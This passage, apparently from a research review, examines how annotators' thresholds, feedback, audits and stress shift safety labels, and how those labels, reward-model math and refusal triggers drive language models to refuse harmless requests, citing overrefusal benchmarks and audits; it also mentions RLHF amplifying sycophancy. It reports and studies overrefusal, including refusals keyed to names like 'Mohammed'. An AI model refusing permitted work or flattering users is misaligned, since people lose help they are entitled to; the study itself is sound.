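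Harmful requests may make up half of a test set but a tiny fraction of everyday use. Experiments on visual search suggest that annotators would miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In one experiment described by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. An annotator looking for one dangerous sentence in a long document might do the same.

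Some of this shift is sensible, since the best threshold rises as harmful requests become rarer. If misses are 20 times as bad as false alarms, the example annotator's best threshold rises from 0.6 to 1.8 when the share of harmful requests falls from 10% to 1%.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. In their simplest experiment, 21 people saw 1,000 dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200, people began to call purplish dots blue. In another experiment, participants judged 800 faces and began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare.

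In the experiment most similar to labeling, participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 written study proposals. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. Participants whose mix stayed the same rejected ambiguous proposals as often at the end as at the beginning. Judging many items in a row therefore did not by itself change their standard, which suggests that the decline in Beck and colleagues' data may not be typical of labeling.

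In the experiments with dots, people's concept of blue widened even when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers instructed and paid them to stay consistent. If a developer's filters improve and fewer harmful requests reach its annotators, the annotators might therefore start flagging borderline requests they used to pass. Their labels would then make the filters look less effective than they are.

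Whether people miss rare items or widen their idea of what counts as one seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects directly. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports their result that people became readier to put an item in the rare category without feedback and more reluctant with it. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" without feedback begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for, while people who get feedback learn that "no" is nearly always right and say it even more.

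The widening is less reliable in practical tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers looked for disease in pictures of skin lesions. When disease was rare, volunteers who received feedback became more conservative, meaning less willing to call a lesion diseased. Those without feedback shifted slightly the other way, but not to a statistically significant degree. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compared novices and experts who looked for cancerous blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that feedback made both groups more conservative when such cells were rare, and that neither group's threshold shifted significantly without it. Annotators who rarely learn whether their labels were right are therefore less likely to develop a bias toward "harmless", but these studies do not show that they will become overcautious.

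### Feedback, audits and blame

Criticism can shift a threshold considerably. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancer in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a tumor. After each block of images, 20 participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. The figures were invented. Another 20 read that they were doing slightly better than average, and 20 received no feedback.

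The people who received bad feedback missed fewer tumors than those who received none (d = 1.63) but had more false alarms (d = 1.29). Their threshold was much lower, with no detectable change in sensitivity. Good feedback had no detectable effect. The table includes three later experiments with the same images, each comparing two groups of 20.

| What participants were told or asked to do | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity |
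|---|---|---|---|
| Told that they missed too many tumors | Fewer (d = 1.63) | More (d = 1.29) | No detectable change |
| Told that they made too many errors of both kinds | No detectable change | More (d = 1.03) | No detectable change |
| Asked to sign a pledge to do their best | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Told why accurate screening matters | Fewer (d = 0.87) | No detectable change | No detectable change |

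People criticized for both kinds of error produced more false alarms than the control group, even though they had read that their false alarm rate was about three times the average. Perhaps they worried more about missing a cancer than about alarming a healthy patient. Annotators criticized for both kinds of error might likewise flag too many harmless requests if missing a request for bomb-making instructions seems much worse to them than an unnecessary refusal.

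Explaining why the task matters seems to have worked better. Fewer misses with no more false alarms would mean higher sensitivity, but the experiment did not detect an increase. With only 20 people per group, it could easily have failed to detect a modest change in either misses or false alarms.

As with the police officers who faced the cannon, the effect may not come from fear or stress. The researchers did not measure anxiety, and the invented figures gave even a calm person good reason to report more tumors. Participants also rated their motivation lower after bad feedback, though they took longer to decide that an image contained no tumor. The cause may not matter much to a developer, since feedback that exaggerates misses would produce overcautious labels whether or not it upsets the labelers.

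Real audits differ because people can lose their jobs over them. According to Steiger and colleagues, moderators told a reporter that "constant measurement for accuracy is as pressurizing as a quota". In India, a message in one freelance moderator's work group said that people who could not meet their targets could leave. These accounts show that moderators feel the pressure, but not how it affects their decisions.

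Whether an audit pushes annotators toward strictness or permissiveness would depend on how it counts errors. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of labels, counts both kinds of error equally and requires 95% accuracy. If 10% of requests are harmful, the example annotator gets 84% right at a threshold of 1.0. Her best threshold when both errors are equally bad is 2.1, but even there she gets only 93% right and misses more than half of the harmful requests. She could get 90% right with no effort by labeling everything harmless. This audit would therefore push her toward permissiveness. The pressure would be weaker in a queue of posts that users or software had already flagged, because more of them would be harmful.

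If auditors checked only the requests an annotator passed, they would find her misses but not her false alarms, which would make flagging the safer choice for her. Blame after a public scandal would have the same effect, since it presumably falls on whoever passed the harmful request. Auditing only the requests she flagged would make passing safer. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on annotators.

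### Mood and unstable labels

Research on the mood of online workers has mostly measured how well they work. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 workers to pick a cartoon that matched their mood before they began one of four kinds of task: finding a store's rating, judging the sentiment of reviews, reading distorted letters or naming the animal in a picture. About 74% of workers reported a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. Those in a pleasant mood produced results of over 20% higher quality, were about 19% more engaged and found the work less demanding.

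These differences do not show that a good mood improves work. The researchers did not assign moods, and workers who are good at such tasks may enjoy them more and earn more from them. The study also provides no evidence about strictness, because it scored each answer only as right or wrong.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing who should label an item. It draws on studies of happiness and performance that mostly used mathematical tasks. The researchers assume the findings apply to annotation because it is also a sequence of separate items. That may be reasonable for speed and accuracy, but mathematical tasks don't involve setting a threshold for harm, as judging harmful requests does.

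Any effect of mood or stress would also have to be distinguishable from annotators' ordinary inconsistency. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label hate speech and label it again later, in English or German. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than dataset builders usually assume. Working in a different language did not make them less consistent, although the researchers had expected it to.

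A changed label is weak evidence that an annotator's state has changed. Suppose an annotator labels 200 requests on a calm day and again on a stressful one, and 20 labels change. If ten change from harmless to harmful and ten the other way, she was inconsistent but no stricter. If 18 change to harmful and two to harmless, she is probably labeling more strictly. Even then, stress may not be the cause, because by the second day she has already seen every request. A second group would have to label the same requests on two calm days to show how much labels change without stress.

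## What overrefusal tests measure and what they have found

If stress makes annotators label too many requests harmful, models trained on their labels should refuse too many requests. Researchers can measure overrefusal without access to the annotators by sending a finished model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting its refusals. In a 2026 audit of 21 models, refusal rates ranged from nearly zero to 41%. A high rate is poor evidence that annotators labeled too cautiously, because models also learn to overrefuse from correct labels and the methods for counting refusals make errors.

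### How the tests work

XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as the question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Writing prompts by hand keeps a test small. OR-Bench (2024), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, used language models to generate about 80,000 harmless prompts and several hundred harmful ones. If a model's true overrefusal rate is 4%, a test with 250 prompts will usually estimate it to within 2.4 percentage points, and a test with 80,000 to within 0.14. But 80,000 prompts are too many to check by hand. If some of the supposedly harmless prompts are harmful, a model that rightly refuses them will appear to overrefuse.

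A judge then decides whether each answer is a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to sort answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They calculated two rates:

overrefusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

If a refusal counts as a judgment that the prompt is harmful, the overrefusal rate is the model's false alarm rate. The harmful compliance rate is similar to a miss rate but can be lower, because a model can respond harmlessly to a harmful prompt without refusing, for instance by correcting a false premise.

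### Results for open-weight models

The 2026 audit covered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The median model refused about 3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Mistral-7B refused 0.04%, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70%. Overrefusal and compliance with harmful requests were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so models that refused more harmless prompts were not generally safer.

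The table shows four of the models. Its last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the published rates with every unsafe answer counted as a miss.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.27 |
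| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.13 |

Airavata refused almost four times as many harmless prompts as Llama-3-8B, yet its c is closer to zero because its larger problem is low sensitivity. With a threshold halfway between the two means, Airavata would still refuse about 24% of harmless prompts and Llama-3-8B about 2%. A cautious threshold therefore explains most of Llama-3-8B's overrefusal but less than half of Airavata's. These estimates are rough, and Qwen's depend on about one unsafe answer.

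A model's overrefusal rate depends heavily on the test. Airavata had the highest rate on OR-Bench but refused only 1.6% of prompts on XSTest. Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia and 17% of harmless statements about minority groups.

The XSTest rates may be too low, however. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided the number of refusals by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 harmless ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, rather than the published 4.2%, and Airavata refused 2.8%.

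### Results for leading commercial models

The audit included no proprietary models. Developers of these models describe overrefusal in system cards and similar documents, often by comparison with earlier models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of any recent model. Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, reports "low unjustified refusals" and gives its test scores as changes from the previous version. Such comparisons show whether a model has improved, but they don't provide a rate that can be compared with the audit's.

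Overrefusal tests can still help distinguish a change in threshold from a change in sensitivity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error, so GPT-6 Astra probably has higher sensitivity. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on one set of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but overrefused more, as a model with a lower threshold for refusing would.

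Commercial models often come with separate classifiers that block requests or answers, so users may see more refusals than the model itself produces. For example, Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" when it ran tests on Claude Fable 5 covering its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But Vals AI, an outside firm that tested the released product, reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another outside firm, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

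Some of this caution is deliberate. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. Anthropic also said these classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

Such safeguards interfere with some tasks more than others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares two versions of one underlying model on a test of scientific research. The version for vetted users scored 75.3%, and the public version, which has stricter safeguards, scored 74.6%. That 0.7-point loss is far smaller than a refusal rate of nearly 100%, but neither figure is evidence about the annotators' judgment.

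### Refusals learned from correct labels

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that this also teaches it to refuse harmless requests with similar wording. In one of their examples, a user wants help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains the phrase "Can you help me" and mentions making a video and endorsing a product. Training links all of these elements to refusal, and Xue and colleagues call the harmless ones refusal triggers.

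To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then paraphrased these requests in three steps, moving further from the original each time. The last version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

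Researchers trained a version of Llama 3 that had almost no tendency to refuse. In one condition, they trained it only on refusals. In another, they gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and ordinary helpful answers a weight of 0.8.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | After training on refusals alone | After training on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
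| Least similar paraphrase | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The results from training on refusals alone are weak evidence that shared wording causes refusals, since a model that learns only to refuse may refuse everything. The mixed training is better evidence, because the model refused less often as the wording moved away from that of the harmful requests. Shared wording cannot explain every refusal, however. In another comparison, the same model refused 96% of grade-school math problems after training with ordinary answers, apparently because training had made refusal its usual response to almost anything.

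Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 helpful answers to requests built from the triggers, without correcting any labels on harmful requests. Refusals of math problems fell to 1%, and refusals of a difficult set of OR-Bench prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. But on one test, the model's rate of failing to refuse harmful prompts rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a mathematical account of the same problem. Training a model to refuse a prompt x changes its parameters, and this also changes its response to other prompts. For another prompt x′,

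change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the parameters. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, and it stayed high throughout training.

The experiment used three models, each trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, two of the models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest refused about 75%, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%. One of these harmless prompts asked how to eliminate jobs at a company, while a harmful prompt asked about "terminating people I don't like". Even if a human evaluator might label both correctly, the model could still learn to refuse both.

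### Refusals that change with the wording

A model can also refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering, they gave about 10,000 prompts to nine models. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.2%.

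The model was set to choose the most likely next word every time, so chance should not explain why it accepted one paraphrase and refused another. This can happen even if the model's threshold is fixed. With a threshold of 1.0, for example, it will accept a wording with an apparent danger of 0.95 and refuse one with an apparent danger of 1.05. Inconsistent refusals are therefore not a sign that the annotators were inconsistent.

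Anonto and colleagues compared each prompt a model refused with the five most similar prompts it had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed them. They classed refusals scoring 0.75 or more as severely inconsistent. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals met this cutoff, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's. Their average scores were much closer, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. The rates differ so much because the cutoff is just above Mistral's average.

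Some of the refusals may also have been justified. The paraphrasing could make keywords milder or harsher, and the filter kept prompts that automatic classifiers placed in the middle of a safety scale. A borderline request may be more dangerous when it is worded more harshly.

That objection is weaker when only a name changes. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, asked models to complete harmless sentences with names typical of different groups. When "John" signed up his kids for an activity, Llama 2-Chat 70B completed the sentence with an art class. When "Mohammed" did, it refused and said it could not promote violence. An annotator who was equally cautious about every request would not produce this difference. The model must have associated the name with danger, whether it learned this from safety labels or from other text.

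### Errors in counting refusals

An automated judge can mistake a hedged answer for a refusal. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, to classify each response as a refusal or not. Three people checked 500 responses that it had marked as refusals, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly. By majority vote, they found that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. Some of these responses stated that the model had no survey data or could not give personal opinions, but then gave a number on the scale.

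If the same share of errors applied elsewhere, a measured overrefusal rate of 10% would really be about 7.3%, provided the judge missed no refusals. The annotators saw only responses already marked as refusals, so they could not have found any that the judge missed. The share of errors may also be higher than 27.2%. A rule-based screen that mostly agreed with the annotators flagged 27.6% of the 500 responses, but 36.5% of all the responses that Gemma had marked as refusals. A random sample of 500 would almost never differ that much by chance, so the sample was probably not representative.

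The judge's errors were concentrated in certain models. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than ordinary ones. Correcting the errors reduced this difference from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B, two models that tend to give long, hedged answers. For the other 24 models, the difference stayed about the same or rose slightly. A judge's errors can therefore make a wordy model look far more cautious than it is, even when correcting them barely changes the average across models.

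Better judges may agree more closely. Al Hasan and Biswas repeated their audit with a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, and the two judges' overrefusal rates had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36, so the estimates of c and d′ depend on the choice of judge. One of the researchers also checked 50 responses on which the judges disagreed, and reported agreeing with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. These add up to more than 50, so both figures can be right only if the check used broader categories than the original labels, which would let the researcher agree with both judges on some responses.

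Anonto et al. and Xue et al. counted refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". This method can count a helpful answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, and can miss a refusal phrased in an unusual way. This may help explain why Llama 2 7B refused 59% of the prompts in Anonto et al.'s test but only 10% of the OR-Bench prompts in the 2026 audit. The prompts also differed, and Anonto et al. added a safety instruction to each of theirs. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that such instructions lower a model's threshold for refusing.

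Training a model on a test's prompts can make its overrefusal rate misleadingly low. Lu, Xu and colleagues used the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest to teach their models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then used XSTest as one of their five measures of overrefusal. A low rate on XSTest may therefore mean only that the models had already seen the prompts.

### What would point to the evaluators

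A developer whose model refuses 10% of harmless requests should therefore consider other explanations before suspecting the annotators. The judge scoring the test may have miscounted refusals, or the developer's policy may forbid some requests that the test treats as harmless. The model may be poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or may react to triggers it learned from correct labels. An overly strict AI judge may also have produced the training labels. Even if human annotators were too cautious, the cause may have been strict guidelines or penalties for missing harmful requests rather than stress.

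Zahraei and colleagues found that OLMo-3-32B refused 9% of sensitive questions after learning from example answers, 19% after preference training and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The final stage used rewards that a program can verify and may have involved no human evaluators. If it involved none, the state evaluators were in cannot explain the rise from 19% to 36%.

To show that annotators were too cautious, a developer would have to find more false alarms and fewer misses in the annotators' own labels, using requests whose correct labels are known. To attribute the shift to stress, the developer would have to assign annotators randomly to stressful and non-stressful conditions and find the shift only in the stressful one.

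The developer could then test whether the shift affects a model by training several models in the same way on the same requests, changing only the labels. OpenAI made a loosely similar comparison between human labels and rule-based rewards. In an invented example, a model trained on correct labels refuses 4% of harmless test requests, one trained on calm annotators' labels refuses 6%, and one trained on stressed annotators' labels refuses 9%. Of the third model's nine percentage points of overrefusal, four would occur even with correct labels, two would come from the annotators' ordinary errors, and three would come from stress.

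Testing the models on harmful requests would show what kind of change stress had caused. If stress had lowered the annotators' threshold for judging a request harmful, the third model should comply with fewer harmful requests than the second. If the third model complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, stress had probably made the annotators worse at telling the two apart.

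## How shifted labels change a trained model

Random mistakes in labels mostly weaken what a model learns, but a mistake shared by a whole team of annotators can reverse it. A small amount of safety data can also have a large effect. In one OpenAI experiment, human labels that made up about 1% of a dataset led a model to refuse every harmless prompt in a test. Nobody appears to have trained a model on labels from stressed annotators, so any estimate of the effect of stress on a model depends on assumptions about how much it shifts the labels.

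### From comparisons to rewards

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward, a number for how good it is, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often annotators prefer one answer to the other. If g is the reward of refusing minus the reward of answering, then

P(refusal preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

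When g is zero, annotators choose the refusal half the time. Solving for g gives the logarithm of the odds:

g = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe how training finds the rewards. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a loss of

−ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of preferred answer − reward of other answer)))]

and training adjusts the rewards to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is largest when the reward model confidently ranks a pair in the wrong order. With many comparisons of the same two answers, the best g is the one that reproduces the share of annotators who chose each.

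Suppose the policy says to answer the question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a toddler. If 30% of comparisons favor refusal, g is −0.85 and answering earns the higher reward. At 45%, g is −0.20 and answering earns only a slightly higher reward. At 55%, g is +0.20 and training favors refusal.

Random errors cannot produce that reversal. Suppose 30% of comparisons would favor refusal, but annotators flip 20% of their labels at random. The share that favors refusal becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and g is −0.49. As long as annotators flip fewer than half of the labels, g keeps its sign.

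Random flips still harm the reward model because they shrink every preference toward zero. If 95% of comparisons favor refusing a request for bomb-making instructions, the same flips reduce that share to 77% and lower g from 2.9 to 1.2. The reward model becomes less decisive about both harmful and harmless requests, much as an annotator does when her sensitivity falls.

Preference data are very noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, the rate expected from two annotators with identical preferences who each flipped 16% of labels at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Some of this apparent noise must be real disagreement about which answer is better. But the estimates suggest that reward models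 already learn from many weak or mistaken preferences, so a modest further shift in the labels could decide close cases.

### From rewards to refusals

The developer next trains the assistant to give answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step:

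new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. If the assistant can only refuse or answer, training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(βg). The table shows the results for the painkiller question, using invented values of β and assuming that the assistant refused 20% of the time before training.

| Comparisons that favor refusal | g | Refusals after weak training (β = 2) | Refusals after strong training (β = 10) |
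|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 4.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 38% (30% with random flips) | −0.49 | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 27.2% | 65.0% |

The last two rows differ in only ten of every hundred comparisons, but after strong training the refusal rate rises from about 3% to 65%. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

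Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the change on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, agreeing earned the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing earned more and decreased on the others. The mathematics also applies to refusals, but the experiment did not cover them.

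Their analysis also implies that a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones, because rewards depend on the logarithm of the odds. Suppose annotators compare a refusal with an answer in each of ten pairs, and 45% choose the refusal in nine of them. In the tenth, the answer includes a graphic detail and 95% choose the refusal. The average g is (9 × −0.20 + 2.94) / 10 = +0.11, so refusing gets a higher reward on average even though most annotators preferred the answer in nine of the ten pairs. An evaluator state that changed reactions to only a few upsetting answers could therefore affect how the assistant treats the whole topic.

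The effect may also spread to other topics, because reward models can learn to reward surface features that happen to accompany the preferred answers, such as length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features of this kind and found that the models' preferences conflicted with those of most humans in 39.4% of evaluations. If annotators prefer refusals on one topic, a reward model might similarly learn to reward apologies in general, although the study does not establish this.

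### Errors that annotators share

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes labeling errors to item difficulty, annotators' lasting tendencies, and situational factors such as fatigue, distraction and hunger. Stress would count as situational. If one annotator is tired on Monday and another is distracted on Thursday, their errors may largely cancel. But a deadline or a public scandal can put a whole team under pressure in the same week, and then their errors may all go in the same direction.

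Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what a common shift would do. If annotators produce a fraction f of the labels under stress, and stress changes the probability of preferring a given answer by δ, then

observed share = unstressed share + f × δ

In one of their examples, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and g rises from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure this share more precisely, but it would not remove the three-percentage-point shift.

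Shared conditions also reduce the independent information in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of people in the same group. Their labels would contain about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the average shift harder to detect but does not change its size.

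By the same formula, stress would have to change preferences by 20 percentage points to move the painkiller question from 30% to 50% in favor of refusal if it affected every label, and by 40 points if it affected half of them. If it affected only a fifth, no change would be large enough. A shift of three points could reverse the preference only on requests where 47 to 50% of comparisons already favored refusal. Stress would therefore probably affect mostly borderline requests, and few annotators would become stressed enough to prefer refusing the question about a Python process.

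Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained annotators come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, though they have no direct evidence of this shift. They do not expect it to cause overrefusal. They predict that a model trained on these labels would offer more support and fewer formulaic refusals on borderline messages, such as those that express suicidal thoughts.

### What voting can and cannot remove

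Developers often give each item to several annotators and take the majority label. If five annotators judge a harmless request independently and each has a probability p of calling it harmful, the majority is wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table applies this to five annotators like the one in the earlier threshold example. It uses the same formula for misses.

| Threshold of all five | False alarms, one annotator | False alarms, majority | Misses, one annotator | Misses, majority |
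|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 3.1% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 24.2% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 0.8% |

Voting makes errors rarer at both thresholds, but it does not cancel a shift that all five annotators share. In relative terms, it magnifies the shift's effect. The shift raises one annotator's false alarm rate by about half but triples the majority's, so the majority would wrongly flag about 86 of 900 harmless requests instead of 28.

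Real annotators also tend to find the same requests confusing, so a larger panel can make a wrong majority more likely. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), as the number of voters who share circumstances grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that those circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 45% of calm annotators and 55% of stressed ones would wrongly call the painkiller question harmful. With five annotators, the majority is wrong 41% of the time when the panel is calm and 59% when it is stressed. With 101 annotators, the figures are about 16% and 84%.

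Averaging ratings has the same weakness. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging k evaluators whose biases have a correlation of ρ removes bias only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent evaluators would. Twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Their independent random errors still shrink to 29% of one evaluator's, so a manager would see consistent averages that were almost as biased as a single person's ratings.

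### Adding human safety labels to small models

Some experiments compare models trained with and without human safety labels. They indicate how strongly such labels can affect refusals, but none measured the annotators' psychological states.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on HH-RLHF. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from the dataset. Their method also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, but it trains the assistant directly on comparisons, without a reward model. After training on the helpfulness comparisons alone, the models refused about 0.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After training on the full dataset, which adds comparisons for harmlessness, the three models refused 34%, 16% and 26% of those prompts. Their refusal rates on harmful prompts rose from around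 1% or less to between 44% and 63%.

The annotators could have caused this without being overcautious. Anthropic had asked them to provoke harmful answers and then judge only which of two answers was more harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues read a sample of the answers that annotators had preferred and judged only 11.8% to be acceptable refusals or explanations. Another 43.7% were harmful, though presumably less so than the alternative. The remaining 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a statement that the model did not understand. Annotators followed the instructions correctly when they chose a useless answer over a dangerous one, but training on these choices taught the models to give useless answers. After training on the full dataset, one model used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

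The same model refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, the model's overall refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 34% to 23%. Part of the overrefusal therefore came from the topics in the harmlessness data, which calmer annotators would not have changed.

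### OpenAI's experiment

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment at OpenAI, with models about the size of GPT-4. The researchers trained one model only for helpfulness, on comparisons that included no requests for unsafe content. They trained a second on the same data plus human safety labels, and a third with rule-based rewards in place of those labels. In the rule-based method, a language model checks each answer against short statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and a formula converts the results into an additional reward.

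The annotators knew the policy and had labeled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they drew four answers from a model and rated them from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to a brief, polite refusal of a harmful prompt, a lower rating to a long-winded refusal, and a 1 to an answer with forbidden content. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, so an annotator's harshness would not have affected the reward model if it applied equally to all four answers. The comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's training data.

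The first model trained on these labels refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set and got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to missing examples. They had told annotators to collect diverse answers but hadn't specified how often the answers to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a low-ranked refusal among their answers. Across the safety data, refusals ranked high three times as often as they ranked low, and the reward model gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same score as helpful answers.

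If a reward model scores refusing a harmless prompt almost as high as answering it, that may be enough to produce constant refusal. Suppose that refusing a harmful prompt scores 3 points more than answering it, while refusing a harmless prompt scores only 0.1 points less. An assistant that can't be sure which kind of prompt it has received then gets a higher expected reward by refusing whenever the chance that the prompt is harmful exceeds about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reward model can rank the responses to both kinds of prompt correctly and still make refusal the best policy for almost all prompts.

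The safety labels also had more influence than their 1% share of the data suggests. The rest of the data contained no unsafe requests, so the reward model must have learned when to refuse mostly from that 1%.

To correct the data, the researchers replaced one less than ideal answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the human-label model. The table gives results for this corrected model and the other two, first from human judges and then from automatic scoring on a separate set of prompts.

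| Training | Answers without forbidden content (people) | Harmless prompts not refused (people) | Answers without forbidden content (automatic) | Harmless prompts not refused (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
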